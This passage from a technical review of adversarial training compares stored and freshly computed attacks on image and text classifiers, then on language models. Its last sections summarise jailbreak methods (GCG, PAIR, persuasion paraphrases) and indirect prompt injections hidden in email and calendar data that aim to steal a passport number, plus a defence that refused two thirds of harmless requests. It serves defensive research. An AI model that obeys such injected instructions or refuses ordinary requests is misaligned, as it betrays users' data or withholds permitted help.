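On the images generated against the retrained network, the ordinary network scored 58.03 and the retrained one 78.61. When each network was attacked directly, the ordinary one scored 57.82 and the retrained one 78.61 (top left and bottom right of the table). The retrained network's score dropped from 89.13 to 78.61 when the attacker switched to attacking it, which is the usual loss, but it kept most of its gain.

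Part of the 21-point gain in the score comes from dividing by clean accuracy, which fell from 95.38% to 87.41%. Plain accuracy on images altered against the network itself rose 14 points, from about 55% to about 69%.

This attack also differs in kind from the perturbations in the rest of this section, which exploit the details of one model's weights within a small budget. An image generator called VQGAN changes the picture's style in up to 50 small steps, with no limit on how much any pixel may change. A group of large pretrained models votes on whether the picture still shows the same class, and the last version that passes is the test image. These changes can affect colour, texture and even shape, and a network can probably learn to ignore many of them in general.

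A comparison in the same paper supports this reading. A network trained with current-model PGD scored 66.18 on images altered to fool that same network, less than the network trained on fixed images. Under a small pixel budget, one would expect the opposite order. The style attack leaves an undefended network with about 55% accuracy, whereas PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 budget brings such a network close to zero, so a simple defence had a better chance of helping. Zhang and colleagues also added a training method designed for small amounts of altered data, but didn't test how much of the improvement came from that method alone.

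*Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) retrained two face-classification networks with perturbations computed only on other networks, and found a small improvement against ordinary white-box attacks. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.30% to 7.22% for one network and from 8.79% to 12.56% for the other. The paper argues that gradient masking doesn't explain the improvement, because perturbations computed on the retrained networks still fooled other, undefended networks about as often as before. So training on other models' perturbations can have some genuine white-box benefit, but both networks still misclassified more than 87% of attacked images.

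*The Power of Many* (2025) does most of the work of making perturbations before training. It computes one general transformation, then uses it during training to produce a different perturbation for each image. This variation could make it harder for a network to learn one fixed pattern. The paper reports the best robustness so far among defences based on data augmentation (training with altered copies of the data), which is a narrower claim than matching current-model training.

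High accuracy under PGD isn't enough to show that a network is robust. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) re-examined the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues built from the features of an adversarially trained network. Networks trained normally on this dataset had high accuracy under PGD, but the paper found that they were not genuinely robust. The same was true of networks trained on datasets that the paper itself had optimised for robustness. The suspiciously steady accuracy of Bender and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network may be another example. A stronger test would combine several attacks, as AutoAttack does, and check that accuracy falls towards zero when the perturbation budget is large enough to change the image completely.

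## Changing or updating the source model

Training on fixed perturbations fails to protect against white-box attacks because the new classifier develops different weak points from the source model. Generating perturbations from the model being trained avoids this problem, but requires a new attack for every weight update. Several methods compromise between these two approaches. The smallest change to the original procedure is to adversarially train the source model before freezing it, in the hope that its weak points will be closer to those of the new classifier.

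### Cascade adversarial training

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* introduced this idea in 2017, after a transfer experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained some 20-layer networks on clean images only, and others with current-model single-step perturbations as well. They then attacked both kinds with perturbations from separately trained networks, at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. "Defended" here means trained with adversarial examples:

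| Source of the perturbations | Network under attack | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| Defended | Clean | 31.6% | 60.1% |
| Clean | Defended | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Defended | Defended | 82.7% | 28.5% |

The iterated attack did far more harm when both networks had the same kind of training. Single-step perturbations from the defended source were weaker against both targets than those from the undefended source. The paper suggests that adversarial training makes the gradient at the clean image point in a less harmful direction. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can get around this.

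If defended networks share weak points that clean networks lack, a clean source is poor preparation for an attack on a defended network. Cascade adversarial training therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network with single-step perturbations of the current model, and freeze it. This is the source model.
2. Run an iterated attack on the source model for the training images, at every budget from 1 to 16 out of 255.
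3. Train the new classifier on clean images, on these fixed perturbations and on single-step perturbations computed on the new classifier itself.

The attack takes about $1.25\varepsilon$ steps at each budget, or about 170 steps per image for all 16 budgets. Training uses 94,000 batches of 128 images, which is about 240 epochs, so ten-step PGD on the current model would take roughly 2,400 steps per image over the full run.

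The researchers gave the source and the new classifier the same starting weights, taken from a network that had already trained for ten epochs. They did this because, in deeper networks, iterated perturbations from two defended networks were less alike if the networks had different starting weights.

They compared three 110-layer networks. The second one used ensemble adversarial training, with single-step perturbations from two frozen clean networks. The last column gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the Carlini-Wagner attack found no successful perturbation within $\varepsilon = 4$:

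| Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | One step, $\varepsilon = 16$ | Iterated, $\varepsilon = 2$ | Iterated, $\varepsilon = 4$ | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model only | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4 |
| Clean sources added | 92.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% | 6 |
| Defended source added | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 5 |

All these attacks are white-box. The first network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, a clear case of label leaking. Training with the extra sources removed this effect. Under the iterated attack at $\varepsilon = 4$, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the defended source than with only clean sources.

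It is hard to credit all 12 points to the source's adversarial training. The defended source's stored perturbations came from an iterated attack, while those from the clean sources came from a single-step attack. The defended source also shared the new classifier's starting weights. A fair test would have run the same iterated attack on a clean source with the same starting weights. The attack used for testing was also weak, with only five steps at $\varepsilon = 4$. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a more thorough search, the three networks withstood the attack on 4, 6 and 5 images, and differences that small could easily be chance.

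The paper also tested a penalty that pulls the network's internal representation of a perturbed image towards that of the clean image (the "unified embedding" of the title). The defended source had already been trained with this penalty. Adding it to the new classifier's training raised accuracy under the iterated attack to 42.5% with the defended source and 38.3% with the clean sources, which shrank the defended source's advantage to about four points. The Carlini-Wagner counts were 15 and 16, respectively.

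*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined cascade training and eight other defences in 2018. Cascade training was one of only two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks could not reduce its accuracy below the figure originally claimed. But that figure was only 16% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$, just under 4 levels out of 255. PGD training on the current model gives over 70% at the same budget.

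Cascade training also changed which transferred attacks a network was weakest against. The researchers attacked each 110-layer network with examples transferred from seven others, at $\varepsilon = 16$. The cascade network did worst against a clean source, with 56.4% accuracy, while the network trained with clean sources kept 77.9% under that attack. The latter network's lowest accuracy was 54.7%, against a source trained with ensemble training and the embedding penalty. Each network was weakest against a kind of source it had not trained on. The researchers suggested using clean and defended sources together, which is close to what PubDef did six years later.

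### What a robust source leaves out

The linear example with 101 features shows why a very robust source can be a bad choice. Its most robust classifier uses only the strong feature and ignores the 100 weak ones. If this classifier is the source model, an attack on it lowers the strong feature's average for "yes" inputs from 1 to 0.7 but leaves the weak features at 0.2, since changing them would not affect its answer.

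A new classifier trained only on these perturbed inputs gets weights of 0.7 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each weak one. It is right on 98.7% of clean inputs and 98% of the stored perturbations. Under a fresh attack, its average score for a "yes" input falls from 4.7 to $4.7 - 0.3 \times (0.7 + 20) = -1.51$, and its accuracy drops to 24%, compared with 28% for the clean model. The new classifier learned nothing from the most robust source's perturbations about the features that make it vulnerable.

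The example is extreme because the source model gives the weak features no weight. If their weights were tiny but positive, FGSM would produce the same perturbations as on the clean model, since it uses only the sign of each weight. Deep networks probably fall in between. In Fowl and colleagues' poisoning experiments, perturbations from an adversarially trained network changed what a new network learned far less than perturbations from a clean network did. This smaller effect protects clean accuracy, but it also suggests that such perturbations disturb non-robust features less.

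### Transfer between clean and robust models

The largest comparison of clean and robust sources is in *Defense That Attacks*. It used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each trained once normally and once with the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues. The attack added momentum and, at each step, averaged the gradient along a path from a black picture to the image. On 2,000 ImageNet images at $\varepsilon = 16$ out of 255, the targets had the following average accuracy:

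| Source | Clean targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Perturbations from robust sources did more harm to both kinds of target. By contrast, clean targets had resisted perturbations from defended sources fairly well in the cascade experiment and in tests of the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

Different training budgets may explain the conflict. The ImageNet networks were trained at $\varepsilon = 2$, an eighth of the test attack's budget. Even at $\varepsilon = 5$, DenseNet201, one of the more robust convolutional networks, had only 9.7% accuracy under white-box PGD, so at $\varepsilon = 16$ an attacker could presumably fool nearly all of these networks directly. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked at the same budget, where PGD often fails to fool even the source model, so its perturbations are less likely to fool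 other models.

*Defense That Attacks* uses the features that models rely on to explain why perturbations from robust models transfer well. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust version of one network relied on the head, body and legs, while the normally trained version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Networks are more likely to share features like the head, body and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts these should fool more networks. The explanation rests on a few example images, but it fits the account of non-robust features and would also explain why robust sources are most dangerous to robust targets.

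The source's training budget may therefore matter as much as whether it was adversarially trained at all. When Tao and colleagues tried to spoil current-model training, they similarly found that a source trained at a quarter of the usual budget did the most damage.

Architecture also matters. The ImageNet attack left 9.02% accuracy between robust convolutional networks and 11.95% between robust transformers. Since the overall average was 13.16%, pairs that mix the two families must average about 22%.

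Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, measured the same effect image by image. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 together with a second network that generates perturbations against it, and tested four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers on the perturbed test images. Of the 2,336 images that the source ResNet-18 misclassified, the other ResNets misclassified 82% to 91%, and the transformers 73% to 81%.

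These shares partly reflect the targets' high overall error rates. The other ResNets misclassified 48% to 58% of all the perturbed images and the transformers 43% to 51%, so a large overlap would have occurred anyway. The specific wrong labels are more informative. When a ResNet and the source were both wrong, their labels differed in 37% to 48% of cases, compared with 54% to 57% for transformers. The source kept 74.3% accuracy, far more than any target, because its training had made it resistant to perturbations that still fooled the others.

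### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

A trainer can also replace the source model from time to time. Once the first new classifier is finished, it becomes the source, and its perturbations are used to train the next one. This makes the source more similar to the classifier being trained. But if each round uses only the newest perturbations, the sign reversals in the theorem by Balcan and colleagues can repeat indefinitely.

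In the 101-feature example, the first round gives each weak feature a weight of $-0.1$. The next attack therefore raises the weak features by 0.3, to an average of 0.5, and the second classifier gives them a weight of 0.5. The third attack lowers them again, which brings the weight back to $-0.1$. Keeping the old perturbed data and training on all of it breaks this cycle:

| Round | Weak weight, newest data only | Accuracy under a fresh attack | Weak weight, all perturbed data | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
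|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.01% | −0.1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 0.020 | 65% |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.01% | 0.011 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 19% | 0.006 | 73% |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.01% | 0.003 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 19% | 0 | 76% |

After two rounds, the weak features average $-0.1$ in one set of the pooled data and 0.5 in the other. The pooled average is 0.2, the same as in clean data. But the features' averages shift together, to 0.3 below the pooled average in one set and 0.3 above it in the other, which adds 0.09 to every entry of their covariance matrix. Fisher's classifier then divides their weight by $1 + 100 \times 0.09 = 10$, so it falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

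From then on the weak weights stay positive, and every new attack repeats the first one. Each further copy lowers the pooled average until it reaches zero in round six, with five sets at $-0.1$ and one at 0.5. The result is the best possible linear classifier for this problem, and the trainer has computed only six attacks.

The pool works because attacks on the weak features take only two forms, and it soon contains both. A deep network can be attacked in many more directions and can learn separate rules for different sets of perturbed images. The experiments with deep networks were much less successful.

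In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a VGG-19 classifier for CIFAR-10 against an attacker, a second network that learned to produce universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools the classifier on most images. In each of 20 rounds, they trained the attacker against the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the attacker's perturbations.

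After every retraining, the classifier got nearly all of the perturbed images right, but the next attacker succeeded again. Attack success fell by 25% from the first round to the last, and after that neither side improved. A universal perturbation can't adapt to the individual image, so one might have expected retraining to work better here than against PGD.

### A pool of more than two million examples

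Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, kept the adversarial examples from earlier rounds of training. They started with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic handwritten digits of a requested class. In each round they tuned the generator for 5,000 steps to make digits that the current classifier got wrong. They added 80,000 of these digits to a growing pool and continued training the classifier on the whole pool until it got almost all of them right. They then reset the generator to its original weights for the next round.

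The tuned generator fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its digits in the first few rounds, and it still did so after 30 rounds, when the pool held about 2.4 million generated digits. The classifier may well have remained resistant to the older digits, but each newly tuned generator produced digits of a kind that was new to the classifier.

An earlier attack searches among the digits that a fixed generator can produce, without tuning the generator to the classifier. Training the classifier on the attack's output soon stopped it. Accumulated examples can evidently protect against an attacker whose options stay the same, even when they don't protect against one who adapts.

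The generated digits did not have to lie within a perturbation budget of a real image. In ten examples that Dunn and colleagues picked for looking like training images, the most changed pixel differed from the nearest training image by 0.838 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the usual 0.3. Some of the apparent success may also come from badly drawn digits. In a related test against another classifier, human judges agreed with the intended label only 80% of the time. A small budget leaves an attacker far fewer options, so the rounds might end better for the defender, but the classifier would still have to resist perturbations that no earlier round had produced.

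### Adversarial model cascades

Old examples also prevent forgetting, where training against a new attack undoes the resistance to an earlier one. In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) changed the attack in every round, starting with FGSM and ending with PGD. In between, they used two less common attacks, virtual adversarial perturbations, which are chosen to change the model's predicted probabilities as much as possible, and the elastic-net attack, which searches for a perturbation that is small under a mixed measure of size.

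In each round, 80% of the perturbed images came from the new attack, and the other 20% came in equal shares from the earlier ones. Each model started with the previous model's weights. When Vijaykeerthy and colleagues started every round from the undefended model instead, performance was "dismal". Training on the weaker attacks first also worked better than training on the stronger ones first.

These were the white-box accuracies on CIFAR-10:

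| Training | FGSM | Virtual adversarial | Elastic-net | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.8% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| FGSM only | 88.0% | 63.5% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| PGD only | 69.3% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 36.5% |
| All four in sequence | 89.4% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 37.5% |

The last model beat each single-attack model on the attack that the single-attack model was trained against, by an average of 2.65 points. This is good evidence that the later rounds did not erase what the model learned in earlier ones, but weaker evidence of robustness. The FGSM budget was large, at 0.3 or about 76 levels out of 255, and 89% accuracy under those conditions suggests label leaking or gradient masking.

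Vijaykeerthy and colleagues also ran stronger versions of the last two attacks. PGD with twice the steps and twice the budget cut accuracy to 2.4%, which the larger budget could explain. But for the elastic-net attack they doubled only the search effort, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 6.1%, so the original attack had probably stopped too early.

Another version of the method takes perturbations from a separate model trained to imitate the classifier. The test attacks came from a second imitation model with the same architecture and training data as the first. On SVHN, accuracy under transferred PGD attacks rose from 28.6% without a defence to 55.5%. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 55.4% to 58.7%, even though the imitation model used in training was almost a copy of the attacker's.

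### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Zheng and colleagues update the perturbations once per epoch instead of waiting for a training run to finish. Their method, ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples), relies on their finding that perturbations transfer very well between versions of the same network from neighbouring epochs, because the weights change little in that time.

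ATTA stores one perturbation for each training image. When the image comes up again in the next epoch, the attack starts from the stored perturbation instead of from zero. With a single attack step per epoch, the update is

$$\delta_{e+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_e + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta_{e+1}, x + \delta_e, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta_{e+1}$ stands for the weights when the image comes up in epoch $e+1$, and $\Pi$ keeps the perturbation within the budget. The classifier trains on $x + \delta_{e+1}$, and the trainer stores $\delta_{e+1}$ for the next epoch. After ten epochs the perturbation is the result of ten steps, as in ten-step PGD, but each step used a slightly different version of the classifier.

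ATTA differs from training on fixed perturbations because its last step always uses the current weights. If a weight has changed sign since the last epoch, the new step moves that feature in the right direction, but it may not move it far enough. A feature perturbed by $-\varepsilon$ must move $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other end of the budget, which takes two epochs with a step of size $\varepsilon$.

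Early in training the weights change quickly, so old perturbations can be misleading. Zheng and colleagues therefore discard the stored perturbations every few epochs and start again. They store perturbations for padded images. With the usual four pixels of padding on each side, each CIFAR-10 perturbation has $40 \times 40 \times 3 = 4{,}800$ values. Storing one for each of the 50,000 training images takes 240 MB at one byte per value.

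On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ATTA reached robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training in a twelfth to a fourteenth of the time. The one-step version had 51.0% accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, and with more steps per epoch ATTA improved on earlier methods by up to 7.2 points. One attack step plus one weight update takes two passes per image, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD, which accounts for a factor of 5.5 in the speed-up. A shorter training schedule probably accounts for much of the rest.

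ATTA's white-box result is far better than any convincingly shown by a method with a frozen clean source, and it takes a similar order of compute. ATTA makes two passes per image in every epoch, whereas the fixed procedure first trains and attacks a source, then makes one pass per image in each later epoch. However, ATTA's perturbations depend on how training goes, so the trainer can't prepare the data in advance.

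The perturbation generator of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues carries over information in another way. It is a network whose weights persist from batch to batch, so what it learns from one image can help it perturb the next. Its architecture also prevents wasteful perturbations, in which swapping the perturbed versions of two images would give the same set of images with smaller changes overall. On CIFAR-10, with the overall size of the perturbation capped at 0.5, they compared it with standard PGD training:

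| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 659 |
| Persistent generator | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 4,037 |

The small gap between PGD and AutoAttack suggests that gradient masking is not a problem, since masking usually widens that gap. But an epoch took six times as long as with PGD. ATTA saves computation because the information it carries forward replaces attack steps, whereas the generator here still needed many training steps for every batch.

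### Clean training before adversarial training

Clean training can also be useful when the resulting model supplies no perturbations. In *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) argue that the first phase of adversarial training is redundant. Their method, delayed adversarial training, replaces that phase with ordinary training on clean images, then trains on PGD examples generated on the current model for the remaining epochs.

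One argument for training on clean images first is that the class boundaries move a lot early in training, so perturbations that take ten attack steps per image to compute are soon out of date. The network can learn the basic content of the images from clean data with a fraction of the computation, and adapt to perturbations later.

Gupta and colleagues report training up to 2.5 times faster, with similar or better accuracy on both clean and attacked images. If a share $s$ of the epochs is clean and the attack takes $T$ steps, the average number of passes per image and epoch is

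$$s + (1-s)(T+1)$$

With $T = 10$, a speed-up of 2.5 means reducing the average compute per epoch from 11 times that of a clean epoch to 4.4 times, which requires clean training for about two thirds of the epochs.

In a sense, the clean model here becomes the new classifier. At the switch, the perturbations are the same as those a frozen clean source with those weights would supply. The trainer then keeps recomputing them, so the classifier can't end up with a rule that works only against the first set.

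### A clean model as a guide

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a clean model contains information about what has been lost. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, or LBGAT (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021), uses this information by taking the training targets from a clean model. The perturbations still come from the robust classifier being trained, as in standard adversarial training.

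Both models output a list of scores, one for each class, before converting them into probabilities. Write $f_\theta$ for the scores of the robust classifier and $g_\phi$ for those of the clean model. Leaving out the weighting between the two terms, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|f_\theta(x+\delta_\theta) - g_\phi(x)\|^2 + L(\phi, x, y) \,\right]$$

The first loss term penalizes differences between the robust classifier's scores on a perturbed image and the clean model's scores on the original. The second is the ordinary loss of the clean model, which trains at the same time instead of staying frozen. Each model can therefore adjust to the other, which keeps the clean model from learning boundaries that the robust one cannot match.

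The scores contain more information than the label. For a picture of a cat, they also show that "dog" is a more plausible answer than "truck". Cui and colleagues argue that the robust classifier inherits the clean model's class boundaries this way, and they found that the guidance improved both robustness and clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, a large network trained with this guidance had 70.3% clean accuracy and 27.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a penalty on differences between the robust classifier's own outputs for clean and perturbed images lowered clean accuracy to 60.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 29.3%.

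LBGAT does not save computation. If both networks are the same size, the clean one adds a twelfth pass to the eleven that ten-step PGD training takes. The clean model supplies training targets in LBGAT, whereas in the fixed procedure it supplies perturbations. Those perturbations prepare the new classifier poorly for a white-box attack because they exploit weaknesses it may not share. The clean model's outputs on clean images remain useful as targets whatever weaknesses the new classifier develops.

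## Text classifiers and language models trained on stored attacks

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so most attacks on text classifiers replace whole words with synonyms and query the model after each change. Repeating this search for every example at every training step takes a lot of computation, so many researchers instead attack a trained model once, store the results and train a new model on them. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that earlier work on training with word substitutions had used only this approach, which they call offline augmentation.

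TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a common choice of attack. It deletes each word in turn to find which matter most to the model's answer, then replaces those with synonyms until the answer changes. Jin and colleagues tested it on BERT, a pretrained language model they had fine-tuned to classify text. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a 20-word film review and 1,134 for a 215-word one, whereas ten-step PGD takes ten passes for an image of any size. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on the short reviews and from 90.9% to 13.6% on the long ones.

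### Retraining on stored word substitutions

Jin and colleagues then collected the altered training examples that had fooled BERT, added them to the original data with their correct labels, and trained BERT again. When TextFooler generated new attacks against the retrained model, accuracy on the short reviews was 18.7%, up from 11.5%. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

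Even this small gain may not be reliable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) repeated the short-review experiment with 7,382 stored TextFooler examples and five random seeds. New attacks succeeded about as often on the retrained models as on models trained only on the original data.

The choice of test attack can hide this failure completely. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, fine-tuned BERT three times on the same long film reviews from IMDB, changing only the random seed. None of the three models had any defence. These are their accuracies under TextFooler:

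| Model | Stored attacks, computed on the first model | New attacks, computed on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Second | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Third | 76.2% | 2.5% |

Someone who tested a defence with stored attacks could therefore measure a gain of more than 70 points even if the defence did nothing. Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out which kind of test they had used.

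The table also shows that these attacks transfer poorly, even between models with the same pretrained weights and training data, whereas PGD perturbations transferred almost completely between similar CIFAR-10 networks. This may be because TextFooler stops as soon as the source model's answer changes, which probably leaves little margin for fooling another model, as with the smallest possible perturbations in the first image experiments. A new classifier may have little to learn from an attack that hardly affects it.

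Si and colleagues added stored attacks to the training data, with mixed results under new attacks. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 1.6% to 3.1%. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, it rose from 6.4% to 12.5%, but accuracy under another synonym attack, PWWS, fell from 28.1% to 24.8%. Gains were much larger in sorting news articles by topic, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 44.6% under TextFooler and from 47.5% to 67.0% under PWWS.

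Robustness improved much more when training also blended the internal representations of pairs of examples, along with their labels. Blending gives the model training points that lie between the stored examples and don't correspond to any real sentence. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 51.8% with both stored attacks and blending, compared with 21.1% with blending alone.

### Stored attacks compared with new ones at every step

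Ivgi and Berant made the most direct comparison with training on attacks against the current model. They used TextFooler and their own attack, a best-first search that can return to an earlier candidate when the current one is unpromising. Both attacks could replace up to a tenth of the words, and filters removed substitutions that seemed to change the meaning or grammar.

For current-model training, half of each batch consisted of new attacks on the model as it stood. A third method used no model at all and simply added randomly chosen substitutions to the data. Ivgi and Berant then ran both attacks on every finished model, and counted an example as robust only if neither attack succeeded:

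| Training | Short reviews (SST-2) | Long reviews (IMDB) | Questions about a paragraph (BoolQ) | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| Stored TextFooler attacks | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56× |
| Stored best-first attacks | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Eight random versions of each text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| Current-model TextFooler attacks | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
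| Current-model best-first attacks | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

Stored attacks did nearly as well as current-model ones on the short reviews, which have only about 28 allowed versions each, so one stored attack per text can cover much of the set. A long review has about $2 \times 10^{64}$ allowed versions, almost none of which one stored attack can cover, and the gap between stored and current-model best-first attacks on long reviews was almost 25 points.

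Random substitutions matched or beat stored attacks on IMDB with a fraction of the computation, although random noise had given image networks no protection against FGSM. The small number of synonyms may explain the difference. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, and the rules allow about 24 replacements. A random version that uses all 24 has about a 7% chance of containing any particular substitution, and eight such versions have a 43% chance of containing it at least once. Random noise is very unlikely to come close to a particular harmful direction in an image with thousands of pixels.

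Storing TextFooler attacks also saved little time on IMDB. Training with stored attacks took 56 times as long as ordinary training, and training with attacks on the current model took 58 times as long. Fine-tuning usually takes only a few epochs, so attacking each example once instead of once per epoch saves much less time than it does over 100 epochs of image training. With best-first search, however, storing the attacks made training 4.5 times faster.

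In these experiments, stored attacks rarely made a text classifier easier to attack, although they did so with the census models. One reason may again be that the attack search stops at the first success. PGD uses the whole budget on every feature, and in the linear example this excess reversed the weak features.

### Attack prompts for language models

A language model that answers requests has no fixed set of classes, so the trainer has to decide what a correct response to an attack would be. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewrites a harmful request until the model answers it instead of refusing. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for such attacks, introduced a training loss with three parts:

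$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x})\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a response. The first part makes a harmful response $\hat{y}$ to the attack prompt $\hat{x}$ less likely, and the second makes a safe response $y_s$ more likely. The third uses ordinary prompts $x$ and responses $y$ to preserve the model's general abilities.

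Training usually continues from the source model's weights because training a large model from scratch would take too much computation. The two models are identical at first, so the stored attacks work equally well on both, but they become outdated as the new model's weights change.

R2D2, the defence in *HarmBench*, keeps updating its attacks during training with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to a request. *MixAT* (2025) combines two kinds of attack that need less computation. It starts with paraphrases of harmful requests, based on a list of general persuasion strategies. It then uses gradient steps on the current model to perturb the paraphrases' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

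*MixAT* compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The middle three columns give the share of 40 harmful requests for which an attack on the finished model succeeded, so lower is better. The next column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model still answered:

| Training | Paraphrases | GCG | At least one of several attacks | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
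|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |

R2D2 and training on paraphrases alone each protected well against the kind of attack they were trained on, but gave little protection against the other kind. Updating the attacks therefore isn't enough if they all come from the same method. R2D2 also refused two thirds of the harmless requests, although *HarmBench* reports that it did well on a general test of conversation.

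The effect of freezing the source is clearer in another *MixAT* experiment, which computed all training attacks on the undefended model. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% with the usual method to 25% on Zephyr-7B, and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B. With 40 requests, these increases amount to only 5 and 11 requests, but three training runs of the usual method on Zephyr-7B all gave 12.5%. The frozen version still gave substantial protection, since the undefended models failed on 100% of requests for Zephyr-7B and 90% for Llama3-8B.

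Attacks found on the undefended Zephyr-7B also made some defences seem stronger than they were. In the PAIR attack, a second language model rewrites the request after reading each reply. PAIR prompts found on the undefended model succeeded on 5% of requests against the paraphrase-trained model, but PAIR succeeded on 32.5% when it targeted the paraphrase-trained model directly. For a model trained only on embedding perturbations, the rate rose from 15% to 55%. MixAT resisted both the transferred and the direct attacks almost completely.

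### Gemini and indirect prompt injection

Google DeepMind found a similar gap in a much larger model. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. They used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections and paired each one with a response that carried out only the user's request. They then trained the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning.

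Shi and colleagues call training a new version on attacks that worked against earlier ones "a natural approach", but they don't specify which version supplied the training attacks. The test attacks are better documented. Injections optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then adapted three attacks to each model, with the aim of stealing a passport number from the conversation:

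| Attack, adapted to the model under test | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which refines many prompts in parallel | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Prompts refined with a critic's suggestions | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Average attack success fell from 89% to 42%, so the new model was harder to attack, but by much less than the results on the old injections suggested. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP did so much better on the calendar. Some of the gap between 18% and 94.6% comes from selection, because the adapted figures count only the best injection each attack found, while the old injections were a large mixed set. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable and had other changes to its training,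 so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the stored attacks.

An old attack is sometimes a stronger test than an adapted one. When Shi and colleagues tried eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, the old attack did better in 8 of 24 comparisons. They suspect an effect like gradient masking, in which the defence gives the attack's search poor feedback without removing the weakness. The 0% in the table could have a similar cause.

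Adding a written warning to the prompt helped more than training did in the calendar test. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. These figures are for the models without the other safeguards in Google's products.

### When stored prompts do generalise

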